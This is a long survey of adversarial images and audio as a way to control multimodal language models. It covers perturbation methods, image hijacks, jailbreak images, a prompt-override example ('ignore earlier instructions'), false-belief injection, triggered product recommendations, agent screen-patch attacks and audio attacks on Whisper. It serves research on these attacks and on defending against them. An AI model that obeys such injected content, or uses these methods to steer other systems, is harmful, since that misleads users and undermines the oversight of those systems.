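# Adversarial images and audio as control channels into multimodal language models

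## How images and sound enter a language model

An adversarial image or sound clip is one that somebody has computationally altered to make an AI model respond in a way they chose. The alteration can be so slight that people notice little or nothing. Researchers first studied such inputs in programs that sort photographs into categories, where the harm was a wrong label. The harm can be greater with multimodal language models, which take images or sound along with text and answer in words. The same model may draft emails, operate other software or refuse dangerous requests, and an altered image can affect all of this.

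A tokenizer splits typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model looks up each token in a table that holds one fixed list of numbers, or vector, per token. This vector is the token's embedding. From the whole sequence of embeddings, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Typed text therefore always reaches the model as a sequence of vectors from this fixed table, while images and sound enter without using the table.

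### From pixels to visual tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. In the usual design an encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the image into vectors, and a projector, a smaller trained component, maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the resulting input as a single sequence:

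(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ)

Each p is a visual token, meaning an embedding made from part of the image, and each e is the embedding of a text token. The embeddings all have the same length, and the language model runs the same computation on both kinds.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, illustrates the process. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) fed it photographs of 448 by 448 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each photograph is 602,112 numbers. The encoder cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. These pass through 32 layers in which patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of sky comes to depend on what is beneath it. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), each patch ends up as 1,280 numbers. The projector joins four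 neighbouring patches end to end, and a two-layer network turns those 5,120 numbers into 3,584, the length of a word embedding in this model. The result is 256 visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which also deals with the Qwen2.5-VL family, reports that these vectors go into the language model's context just as word embeddings do.

At any one position, typed text can supply only one of roughly 152,000 fixed vectors of 3,584 numbers, while a picture supplies a vector computed from its pixels rather than chosen from a fixed table. Arokiaraj and colleagues put the text vocabulary at 152,064 entries; the Qwen Team's figure is 151,646.

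Other models follow a similar design but use different numbers of patches and tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages these down to 256, and projects them with a single linear map. Both designs convert pixels into visual tokens through continuous arithmetic, so making a pixel one per cent brighter shifts the tokens slightly, whereas a word can't be changed by such a small amount. Attackers can use calculus to find the direction of the shift, which makes the attacks in this field possible.

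### From sound waves to audio tokens

An audio-language model treats sound in much the same way. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose input starts as a waveform of 16,000 samples per second. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, with 128 pitch bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns these columns into a shorter sequence of vectors, each covering about 40 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech start as 160,000 samples, become about 1,000 columns, and reach the language model as about 250 audio tokens.

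Newer systems use fewer audio tokens per second. Qwen3-Omni, as described in *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), and LFM2-Audio, as described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), both produce 12.5. LFM2-Audio also combines two approaches, taking in sound as continuous embeddings but producing it through discrete codes, which are entries in a fixed list.

Some models also use discrete codes for input. In MiMo-V2.6 (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026), images pass through an encoder and projector as usual, but sound first passes through a quantizer, which rounds each 40-millisecond frame to 20 codes, one from each of 20 lists. The model looks up a vector for each code, adds the 20 vectors together, processes the frames in groups of four and projects each group to one embedding. The rounding matters to an attacker because a small change in the sound may leave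 every code unchanged, and because the gradient, which an attacker uses to choose how to change the sound, does not pass cleanly through a rounding step. Even with rounding, the final sound embeddings are vectors that appear in no word table.

### Why these embeddings need not match any word

A typical projector is not trained to make its outputs match the vectors in the language model's word table. Krojer and colleagues trained theirs on captioned images, with a loss that depended only on how probable the language model made the correct caption. A visual token that leads to the right caption therefore scores well wherever it lies. The language model accepts any vector of the right dimension as input, since its layers multiply and add numbers whether or not they came from the table. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that word vectors are so sparse in a space of this size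 that an arbitrary vector will very probably be far from all of them.

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, measured how far audio tokens lie from word vectors. They connected a speech encoder to several language models through one trained matrix with some rescaling, without changing the encoder or the language models. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A typical word vector had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 to its nearest neighbor, while a typical audio token had a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.14 to the nearest word vector. Gemma-2-2B, a model trained on text alone, still transcribed clearly read speech from such tokens with only 3.24% of words wrong.

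This result shows that a language model can take precise, usable information from embeddings that resemble no entry in its vocabulary. But the information in this case was speech, which consists of ordinary words, so an embedding's distance from the vocabulary does not by itself show that it has a meaning beyond words. Nor does that distance alone show that a suspicious image is adversarial, because harmless inputs also produce embeddings far from the vocabulary.

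An image or recording cannot produce every possible embedding. The audio tokens that Kielian and colleagues derived from the Whisper-Small encoder occupy at most 769 of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's embedding space. Some designers restrict the projector further by making each output a weighted mixture of word vectors, which leaves an attacker a smaller region to search.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

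An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model behave as an attacker intends. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that each pixel value or audio sample may change, though any number of them may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one rise or fall by at most 8.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. For an attacker with a particular output in mind, each step is

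xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and the loss L rises as the model makes the attacker's chosen words less probable. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss, and the attacker moves each value a small distance α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original picture back to that limit. The attacker repeats these steps until the loss stops falling, without changing the model's weights. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because they were raising the loss on a correct label. When they ran the method from 100,000 random starting points on classifiers of digits and small photographs, the final losses were very close together, so at least for those models, success did not depend on a lucky start.

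An attack on a language model can reach a low loss without making the model produce the target text. Attackers usually compute the loss by giving the model the correct earlier words of the target sentence and measuring the probability it assigns to the next one, but in use the model has to generate those earlier words itself. Arokiaraj and colleagues attacked 200 photographs with a short, harmless caption as the target. On 47 of them the first-stage loss fell below the threshold, but on nine of those 47 the target word never appeared when the model generated text freely. Studies therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the perturbation was meant to cause. Each study sets its own criterion for success, and some are far stricter than others.

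Computing the gradient in the formula requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker who can only send inputs and see outputs, as with most commercial systems, has black-box access. This attacker must either search by trial and error or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised against.

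An adversarial image can work across many questions (universality) without working on other models (transfer). In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) optimised a single image using the loss summed over thousands of user instructions, so that it would work whatever the user asked, then tested it on held-out instructions. They coined the term image hijack for an adversarial image that controls a model's behaviour across many questions. Their hijacks worked very well on new questions, but the success rate was 0% when they moved images made for LLaVA-13B to another vision-language model, BLIP-2, or the other way round.

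Bailey and colleagues also distinguish between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it. A content attack makes the model respond as though the image or sound contained something that is not there, such as by describing a photograph of a cat as a lorry. A behaviour attack acts like an instruction, changing how the model responds to whatever the user asks. For instance, it might make every answer end in the same web link. The two categories can overlap, since a perturbation could change the model's behaviour by making it respond as though the picture contained a written order.

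### Soft prompts

Researchers were steering language models with vectors that don't correspond to words before anyone attacked one through an image. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used such vectors to adapt a large model to a new task without retraining it. They froze the model, placed a few extra vectors in front of the user's text, and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent until the model did the task well. This technique is called prompt tuning, and the sequence of directly optimised vectors is called a soft prompt. For their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. With this model, prompt tuning matched the results of retraining the whole model on a standard set of language tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

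The visual tokens of an adversarial image occupy the same kind of place in the input as a soft prompt, and gradient descent shapes both. But the attacker has less control than someone tuning a soft prompt, who sets every number in the vectors directly. The attacker can change only the image's pixels, usually by a limited amount, and the encoder and projector then convert those pixels into vectors.

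### Three tests for a reading in words

An embedding has a reading in words if some text expresses what it does. Researchers use three methods to test for such a reading, and these can give conflicting results.

The simplest way to interpret an embedding is to look up the entries in the model's vocabulary table that are most similar to it. Lester and colleagues tried this on their soft prompts. The nearest entries to a single vector often formed a sensible cluster, such as several spellings and forms of "technology", but the entries for successive vectors made little sense when read in order.

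A more lenient test compares a visual token's embedding with the vectors of words in context. The word "stories" has the same embedding in the table whether it means tales or floors, but inside the language model its vector changes with the surrounding sentence. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through the language model, stored these intermediate vectors, and found the ones nearest to each visual token. A patch showing a tall building, for example, matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many floors. Across 15 vision-language models, their automated judge rated 68% of visual tokens interpretable by this method, compared with 32% using the nearest vocabulary items.

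Neither comparison measures how an embedding affects the model's output. To test that, researchers can look for a text prompt with the same effect. They replace the embedding with words, ask the model many questions, and check whether the answers match those it gives with the embedding. This is the most demanding of the tests. Finding such a prompt is conclusive, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

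*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the vocabulary items nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can form readable text that misdescribes what the prompt does. The researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a term to the loss that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, such as the definition of another task. Average accuracy at sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, even though the nearest vocabulary items reproduced the unrelated text almost word for word.

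A soft prompt can also have nearly the same effect as an ordinary text prompt, wherever its vectors lie. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports soft prompts optimised to reproduce the output probabilities of a text prompt, which came close when given enough sample documents. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this for protection, replacing a developer's standing instructions with a soft prompt that keeps their function but makes the wording nearly impossible to recover. Bailey and colleagues also matched effects rather than vectors when working with images. Pushing an image's embeddings towards those of a text prompt had no useful effect on the model, so they optimised the image to reproduce the prompt's effect on the output, with much better results.

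These experiments bear on whether control can enter a language model through embeddings that no words express. They can be read in three ways, and many researchers have produced results that support more than one. On the first reading, the adversarial input acts as a prompt with no text equivalent and steers the model much as an instruction would. On the second, it carries hidden words or recognisable content that people miss and the model processes as it would a caption or a spoken command. On the third, it exploits accidental features of one model's internals, without acting as an instruction or carrying a message.

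## Images that control what a model says

In mid-2023, several research groups attacking the earliest open vision-language models found the first evidence that an image could steer a language model's answers, and not just spoil its description of a picture. Most of these models joined an image encoder to an existing chatbot. The groups had different aims, and some checked more carefully than others whether an image kept working when the user changed the question.

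### Three attacks from 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether chatbots trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. They started from images of random noise and changed the pixels until the model was likely to open its reply with an offensive phrase chosen in advance. This worked in every trial on three open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA needed changes only about a third as large as MiniGPT-4 did. The attack had to control only the opening words, because a model that had begun a harmful reply kept producing harmful text on its own.

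In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) found that one image could affect replies to harmful requests even though the loss used to optimise it included no user requests. They optimised the image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable, then paired it with 40 harmful requests and judged the replies by hand. The 66 sentences did not cover violence or crime, but a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 complied with 80.0% of requests on those subjects when given an image altered by at most 16/255, compared with 50.1% when given an ordinary picture.

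A second test suggests that the image had a more specific effect than disabling the model's safety training, which was evidently weak to begin with. Qi and colleagues gave the model 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. With an image optimised without any limit on the changes, the share of continuations attacking people's identity rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, while the share that were sexually explicit rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. The increase was larger for the kind of text in the 66 sentences. Qi and colleagues had designed the attack by analogy with prompt tuning, with the 66 sentences as training examples, and this pattern fits the analogy.

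In both of these experiments, the person supplying the image could also be the one asking the questions. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead considered an innocent user who receives a doctored picture or recording and asks a chatbot about it. They made seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT produce text the researchers had chosen. They also got the models to follow an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, for the rest of the conversation. The models could still answer questions about the picture.

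The effect lasted because the image made the model write out the instruction in its first reply, as though it had decided on its own to follow it. Chat software feeds earlier replies back to the model, so from the second turn onwards the instruction was present as ordinary text. The image directly controlled only the first reply, so this demonstration provides only limited evidence about control without words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described their examples as proofs of concept, gave no success rates, and set no limit on how much the image could change.

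### Training one image for every question

In a paper presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bailey and colleagues generalized these scattered demonstrations into a method and measured its success rates. They considered an AI assistant that browses the web, reads its user's email and sends messages. Someone who plants an image on a web page can't know what the assistant's user will ask, so the image has to work for any request.

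Their method, Behaviour Matching, starts from a rule B that assigns a desired response to every possible user request. The attacker then looks for the image that minimises a single sum:

x̂ = argminₓ Σ_{c ∈ C} L( M(x, c, B(c)), B(c) )

x is the image, C is a large collection of user requests, and c is one of those requests. B(c) is the response the attacker wants to request c. M(x, c, B(c)) represents the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, given the image, the request and the preceding tokens of the desired response. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the desired tokens. A desired token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Σ adds up the losses for all the requests, and argmin selects the image with the lowest total. Averaging the losses instead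 of adding them would select the same image.

To make the model always give the same answer, the attacker uses a simple rule B that sets B(c) to the same sentence for every c. B(c) can also depend on the request, and then the model has to keep processing what the user wrote to produce the right output.

The image works on new requests because its loss is summed over many requests. Optimising for a single request can produce pixel changes that make the target more probable only with that request's particular words. Across thousands of requests, changes that help with some and hurt with others largely cancel, while changes that help with nearly all of them add up. The pixels are in effect trained like a model's weights, and they generalise to new data for the same reason. *VisInject* (2026) likewise attributes an image's success across different wordings to a loss averaged over those wordings.

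Images optimised without this step can fail far more often when the question changes. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised each image on one question, using projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted a success only if the reply matched the target character for character. On InternVL-2.5, an open eight-billion-parameter model, the images succeeded in 92.8% of trials with the original question, 34.1% with a rephrased question and 3.5% with an unrelated one. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 69.2%, 52.0% and 23.8%.

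Training an image on more questions does not always make it work on new ones. Wang and colleagues found that when an image failed on a new question, the model's attention had shifted back from the image to the text. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one.) They added a term to the loss that rewards attention to the image. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with one target sentence, images trained with extra questions but without this term succeeded on only 14.0% of unrelated questions. Adding the term raised this to 99.6%. Bailey and colleagues succeeded without an attention term, perhaps because their 52,000 training requests were so varied, or because LLaVA was easier to control.

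### What the images could make LLaVA do

Bailey and colleagues tested Behaviour Matching on a version of LLaVA built from an image encoder and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They set three tasks:

- **A chosen string.** The model had to answer every request with one sentence sending the user to a malicious website. The whole output had to match exactly, apart from spaces at the ends.
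- **Copying into a template.** The model had to write a command that would email the user's own request to the attacker. The command had to be valid and contain the full request.
- **Answering harmful requests.** The model had to make a reasonable effort to comply with a request that its safety training should have led it to refuse. The researchers judged these replies by hand.

The first test used 1,000 requests that the image had not met in training, and the third used 100. Bailey and colleagues report these success rates:

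| Largest change per pixel value | Chosen string | Copying into a template | Answering harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Control over the output appears abruptly as the perturbation grows. A perturbation of 2/255 never made the model produce the sentence, while one of 4/255, which is still barely visible, did so in 94% of trials. Exact matching probably makes the jump look sharper than it is, since a reply with one wrong letter in the web address counts as a complete failure.

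Of the first two tasks, the copying task is more informative, because a model that gives everyone the same sentence might have stopped processing the user's words. To fill in the template, the model must keep track of the request and copy it into a particular place without answering it, much as it would if told to. Bailey and colleagues also checked that this did not depend on one starting picture or on familiar wording. They took five random photographs and gave each a template made of words drawn at random from a dictionary. At 32/255, the average success rate was 90%.

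The attack's success rate on harmful requests fell to 64% when the attacker had no limit, even though more freedom should help. This happened because the training targets consisted only of an agreeable opening phrase. Late in training, some images matched these targets so well that the model produced the phrase and stopped.

An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. For this case, Bailey and colleagues trained square patches whose pixels could take any value. A patch covering 7% of the picture made the model output the chosen string in 95% of trials, but the copying task succeeded in only 4%. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to produce the string reliably, and readable words from the target sentence began to appear in the patch.

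On the same model, text optimised for the same purpose produced the exact string in only 13.5% of trials.

### Matching the effect of a text prompt

Behaviour Matching needs examples of the desired responses, which are hard to write for some behaviours. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. This belief should affect answers about nearby restaurants, train journeys and the view from the top, but leave most other answers unchanged. Writing thousands of such examples would take a lot of work, while stating the belief in a text prompt takes one sentence. An attacker would therefore like to make an image that has the same effect as that prompt.

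Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and later Bailey and colleagues, tried the obvious approach of changing the image until its visual tokens resembled the embeddings of the sentence. Neither group succeeded, and both attribute the failure to the modality gap, a separation between image embeddings and text embeddings.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this phenomenon the modality gap. They studied models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text and learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Even after training, image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues trace this to two causes. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, so the two encoders start out with different cones. The training method then keeps the cones some distance apart.

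In a model like LLaVA, image embeddings are even less likely to match word embeddings, because the image encoder and the table of word embeddings come from different models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that PandaGPT's encoder compresses a whole image into a vector the size of a single text token, which leaves little room to imitate a sentence token by token. They also note that if the match succeeded, the visual tokens would no longer describe the picture, so the model could not discuss it with the user.

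Still, the gap does not block every attack of this kind. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, first searched for a text prompt that made a model write very long responses. They then altered photographs so that each visual token was closer in direction to one of the prompt's token embeddings. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average length of Qwen2-VL's descriptions rose from 158 tokens to the limit of 1,024, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 108 to the same limit. Random noise of similar strength did not have this effect.

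Output length is a much cruder target than a belief about the Eiffel Tower, though. The prompts that worked best were only two tokens long, repeated to fill all the image's positions. When Luo and colleagues used a sequence of 32 different positions instead, the average output length fell from 1,014 to 883 tokens. They suggest that repetition suits images, which contain a lot of redundancy. The modality gap may therefore allow a coarse push toward a prompt while preventing an image from imitating a detailed sentence.

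Bailey and colleagues call their way around the gap Prompt Matching. The attacker first runs the model with the text prompt p, an ordinary image I and a user request c, and records the probability of every possible next token at each step. The attacker then trains a new image x̂ to give the same probabilities when the prompt is absent:

M(x̂, c) ≈ M(I, p + c) for every request c

This is Behaviour Matching with the recorded probabilities as the desired response. The probabilities carry more information than the words of the reply. If a user asks for the capital of the United States, the model will answer correctly whether or not a prompt includes the claim that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, so the words contain no trace of the prompt. The probabilities of the words that the model did not choose may still shift a little, and the attacker can match those shifts across tens of thousands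 of requests. The requests can therefore come from a generic collection unrelated to the prompt.

An image can also be trained to imitate a steering vector instead of a text prompt. Developers add steering vectors to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. *VISOR* (2025) trains one image to produce, across many prompts, activations close to those a steering vector would have caused. In *VISOR++* (2025), a single image imitated steering vectors in two vision-language models. Its effects on behaviour were close to those of the vectors, and it caused no loss of performance on a standard test of general knowledge.

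### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

To test Prompt Matching, Bailey and colleagues wrote a prompt that told LLaVA to ignore earlier instructions and to remember as a fact that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, beside the Colosseum. They then trained a picture of a French village to have the same effect on the model as the prompt. They asked 20 new questions whose answers should depend on the tower's location, and judged by hand whether each reply was consistent with the tower being in Rome.

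The text prompt itself succeeded on all 20 questions, and the untrained picture of the village succeeded on none. The best image, trained with no limit on the changes, succeeded on 17 of the 20 questions (85%).

Some of the successes only repeated the prompt. For example, when asked where the Eiffel Tower was, the model replied that it was in Rome, next to the Colosseum. But when asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber. The prompt mentions no river, so the model had to combine the false location with something it already knew about Rome. The image had therefore changed something the model could use in further reasoning, rather than only making the words "Eiffel Tower" trigger a stock phrase.

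It is less clear what the image changed. The training requests included 52,000 ordinary instructions and 30,000 requests, in ten different wordings, to repeat the previous sentence. With the text prompt in place, a model answering a repeat request would presumably recite part of the prompt, so more than a third of the training examples may have trained the image to make the model produce the prompt's wording. This would help explain why the false belief took hold so well, and it leaves open the possibility that the image worked by making the model respond as though it had read the prompt. The comparisons with the village picture and the text prompt can't settle this, or rule out the simpler explanation that the image strengthened the model's associations with Rome in general. A test with an ordinary photograph of Rome, or with questions about other Parisian landmarks, would have helped.

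Instilling the false belief also required far more visible changes to the image than the other attacks did. At 4/255, which was enough to control the output string in 94% of trials, the image changed none of the 20 answers. The success rate was 5% (one question) at 8/255, 10% at 16/255, 40% at 32/255 and 70% at 64/255. It passed 80% only when the image no longer had to resemble a normal picture. Bailey and colleagues say in their summary that every type of attack passed 80% and that the attacks need only small changes to the image. Both statements hold for the chosen string and for harmful requests, but not together for the false belief.

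The evidence is strongest for the simplest kind of control. A nearly invisible change to an image can make a model output a chosen sentence or apply a fixed operation to whatever the user writes. The one test of whether an image can give a model a belief that affects its other answers needed an obviously altered image and asked only a few questions.

### Attacks on newer models

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were early designs, and an attack on them might have exploited weaknesses that later training removed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that images can still control at least the output of newer open models.

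In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), altered pictures make LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL begin their replies with the same string of random-looking symbols instead of describing a painting or a portrait. No normal reply would contain such a string, so the models can't have been close to producing it without the alterations. In the printed examples, the replies then tend to break down into repeated fragments.

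Wang and colleagues used this attack as one of their baselines and found that its success depended heavily on the question. On Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025, it succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the question used in training but only 0.3% with unrelated questions. Their own method, with the added attention term, succeeded with unrelated questions in 66.2% of trials on Qwen2.5-VL and 95.7% on InternVL-2.5. These figures are for a budget of 16/255, four times the budget at which Bailey and colleagues first got reliable control of LLaVA. The studies used different training methods and targets, so the comparison does not establish that newer models are harder to attack.

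Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, made images that leave the model's behaviour normal until the user raises a particular topic. For example, a user might upload a holiday photograph, ask where it was taken, chat about other things and then ask which stock to buy. The model then recommends GameStop. Other images made models recommend a particular phone, a fictitious political party or a car that does not exist. The responses often included made-up reasons for the recommendation.

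One part of the loss rewards the normal answer to an ordinary first question, and the other rewards the attacker's sentence when the trigger question comes later. Schlarmann and Hein also varied the number of turns between the two questions during training, up to a total of eight. This extends the Behaviour Matching approach from varied requests to varied conversations. An image trained on the trigger question alone failed almost completely after the first turn.

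The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every combination of model and target produced some successes, including in conversations of up to 27 turns and more than 10,000 tokens on topics not used in training. Success rates varied widely between targets, and Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL. But an attacker can try many images in private and publish only the ones that work, so even a moderate success rate would be useful.

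A conversation counted as a success only if no earlier reply contained keywords connected with the target. This rules out the mechanism that Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on, in which the model writes out an instruction and then follows it. When the user asks about stocks, the text of the conversation has not mentioned GameStop, so the recommendation can only have come from the image's visual tokens, which are still in the input. The result is good evidence of a behaviour attack in a recent model, since the image acts as a conditional instruction, "if the user asks about stocks, recommend GameStop".

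Similar attacks work on systems that act for their users. *MIP against Agent* (2025) concerns agents that operate a computer by taking screenshots and choosing what to click or type. These agents resemble the assistant that Bailey and colleagues had imagined. The paper's adversarial patches, placed within an image on the screen, kept working with user requests and screen layouts that weren't used to train them.

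The newer models that Wang and colleagues and Schlarmann and Hein attacked have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and both teams had full access to the weights. Schlarmann and Hein found that their images worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, but they describe attacks on models available only through a paid interface as an open challenge. Both teams trained their images on fixed target sentences, and neither repeated Prompt Matching or the Eiffel Tower test, so that result still depends on 20 questions put to one model from 2023.

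## Sound that controls what a model says

Researchers controlled speech recognition systems with altered recordings about five years before they did the same to chatbots with altered images. A speech recogniser only writes down what people say, so the first attacks made it write a sentence that nobody had spoken. Later attacks switched a recogniser to a different task, and more recent ones target audio-language models, which can answer a recording as well as transcribe it.

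### Putting words into a recording

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser from Mozilla. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and estimates the probability of each letter in each frame. With full access to its weights, they took 100 recordings of people speaking and picked ten wrong sentences at random for each. For each sentence, they used gradient descent to alter the recording until DeepSpeech transcribed it as that sentence. Every attack succeeded, with no wrong letters in the transcript.

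They measured how loud the added sound δ was compared with the original recording x:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

On average, the added sound's peak was 31 decibels below that of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe sentences from clips of classical music, though the added sound was somewhat louder, at −20 decibels. It could also make DeepSpeech output 50 letters per second of audio, which is the system's maximum and roughly three times the pace of normal speech. The added sound therefore doesn't need to resemble a voice reading the sentence. Erasing speech was easiest, since a change quieter than −45 decibels could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

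These are content attacks, so they give an attacker control only if another program acts on the transcript. Each altered recording also needed its own optimisation, and none worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

### Silencing Whisper and switching its task

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, generates its transcript token by token, as a language model does. Some tokens are not words. One marks the end of the transcript, and another, which the operator's software sets in advance, determines whether Whisper transcribes the speech or translates it into English.

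Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, created a burst of sound lasting 0.64 seconds that silences Whisper when placed in front of a recording. They wanted one burst x̃ that would work with any speech, so they optimised it over many recordings at once:

x̃ = argmaxₓ̃ Πⱼ P( y₁ = end | x̃ ⊕ xⱼ )

Here xⱼ is one of the training recordings, ⊕ joins two sounds end to end, and y₁ is the first token Whisper outputs. If that token is the end marker, the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues made a separate burst for each of eight versions of Whisper, and the bursts produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of new recordings. Random noise in the same position had no effect. They limited the burst's amplitude to 0.02, where a waveform's maximum is normally 1, and they expect people to hear it as something like static.

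The burst's effect is easy to describe, but the burst has no spoken equivalent because nobody can pronounce the end marker. Bursts made for one version of Whisper also silenced no recordings on the others. Raina and colleagues explain this by comparing which tokens have similar vectors in each version. An ordinary word such as "zoo" has much the same neighbours in every version, but the end marker's neighbours differ, so there may be no sound that all versions associate with it.

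Their own figures support this explanation only weakly. They would rule out a shared burst if the end marker's position differed between two versions by more than a set limit. Four of the five pairs they tested for transfer were within that limit, but no burst transferred. A burst trained on several versions at once sometimes worked on two of them, so a shared burst can exist.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same approach to change Whisper's task. They set Whisper to transcribe French, then optimised a burst to make it write what it would have written if set to translate. They tried three strengths:

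| Sound placed before the French speech | Amplitude limit | Average probability that the output is English | Translation quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.42 |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.63 |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| None, with Whisper set to translate | – | 100% | 17.4 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. With the strongest burst, Whisper's BLEU score was as high as when it was properly set to translate.

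This attack controls Whisper's mode, but the English text still depends on what the speaker said, much as LLaVA's output in the copying task depended on the user's request. For each recording, the output was either almost entirely English or almost entirely French, and a weaker burst switched fewer recordings instead of producing half-translated text. Whisper was already trained to do both tasks, so the experiment shows only that a sound can select between them.

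The strongest burst is conspicuous. It lasts five seconds, and its amplitude limit is above the normal maximum for a waveform, so its loudness was effectively unconstrained. The quiet burst worked on fewer than half of the recordings. The bursts may also have sometimes carried words. With Russian speech, 167 of the translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one when Whisper translated normally. Raina and Gales suggest that Whisper was transcribing the burst itself.

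In a speech language model, the task usually comes from a written instruction instead of a special token. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that universal sound segments can silence the model, or override this instruction and make the model do a different task, with success rates above 95%. Other segments suppress the output only for speakers of a certain gender or language, even though no written rule makes that distinction.

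### How sound differs from images as a route in

Unlike an image, speech reaches a model over time, so an attacker interfering with live speech has to act before hearing all of it. A burst of sound at the start gets around this because it works regardless of what is said next.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried predicting the rest of the speech instead. Their system transcribes the first few seconds and has Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, continue the text. A small network then turns the opening audio and the predicted words into three seconds of noise. The whole process takes 0.6 seconds on average. Although the speech had 100 times the energy of the noise, the share of words that the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 got wrong rose from 2.05% to as much as 35.63%. The predicted text accounted for up to 20 percentage points of the effect.

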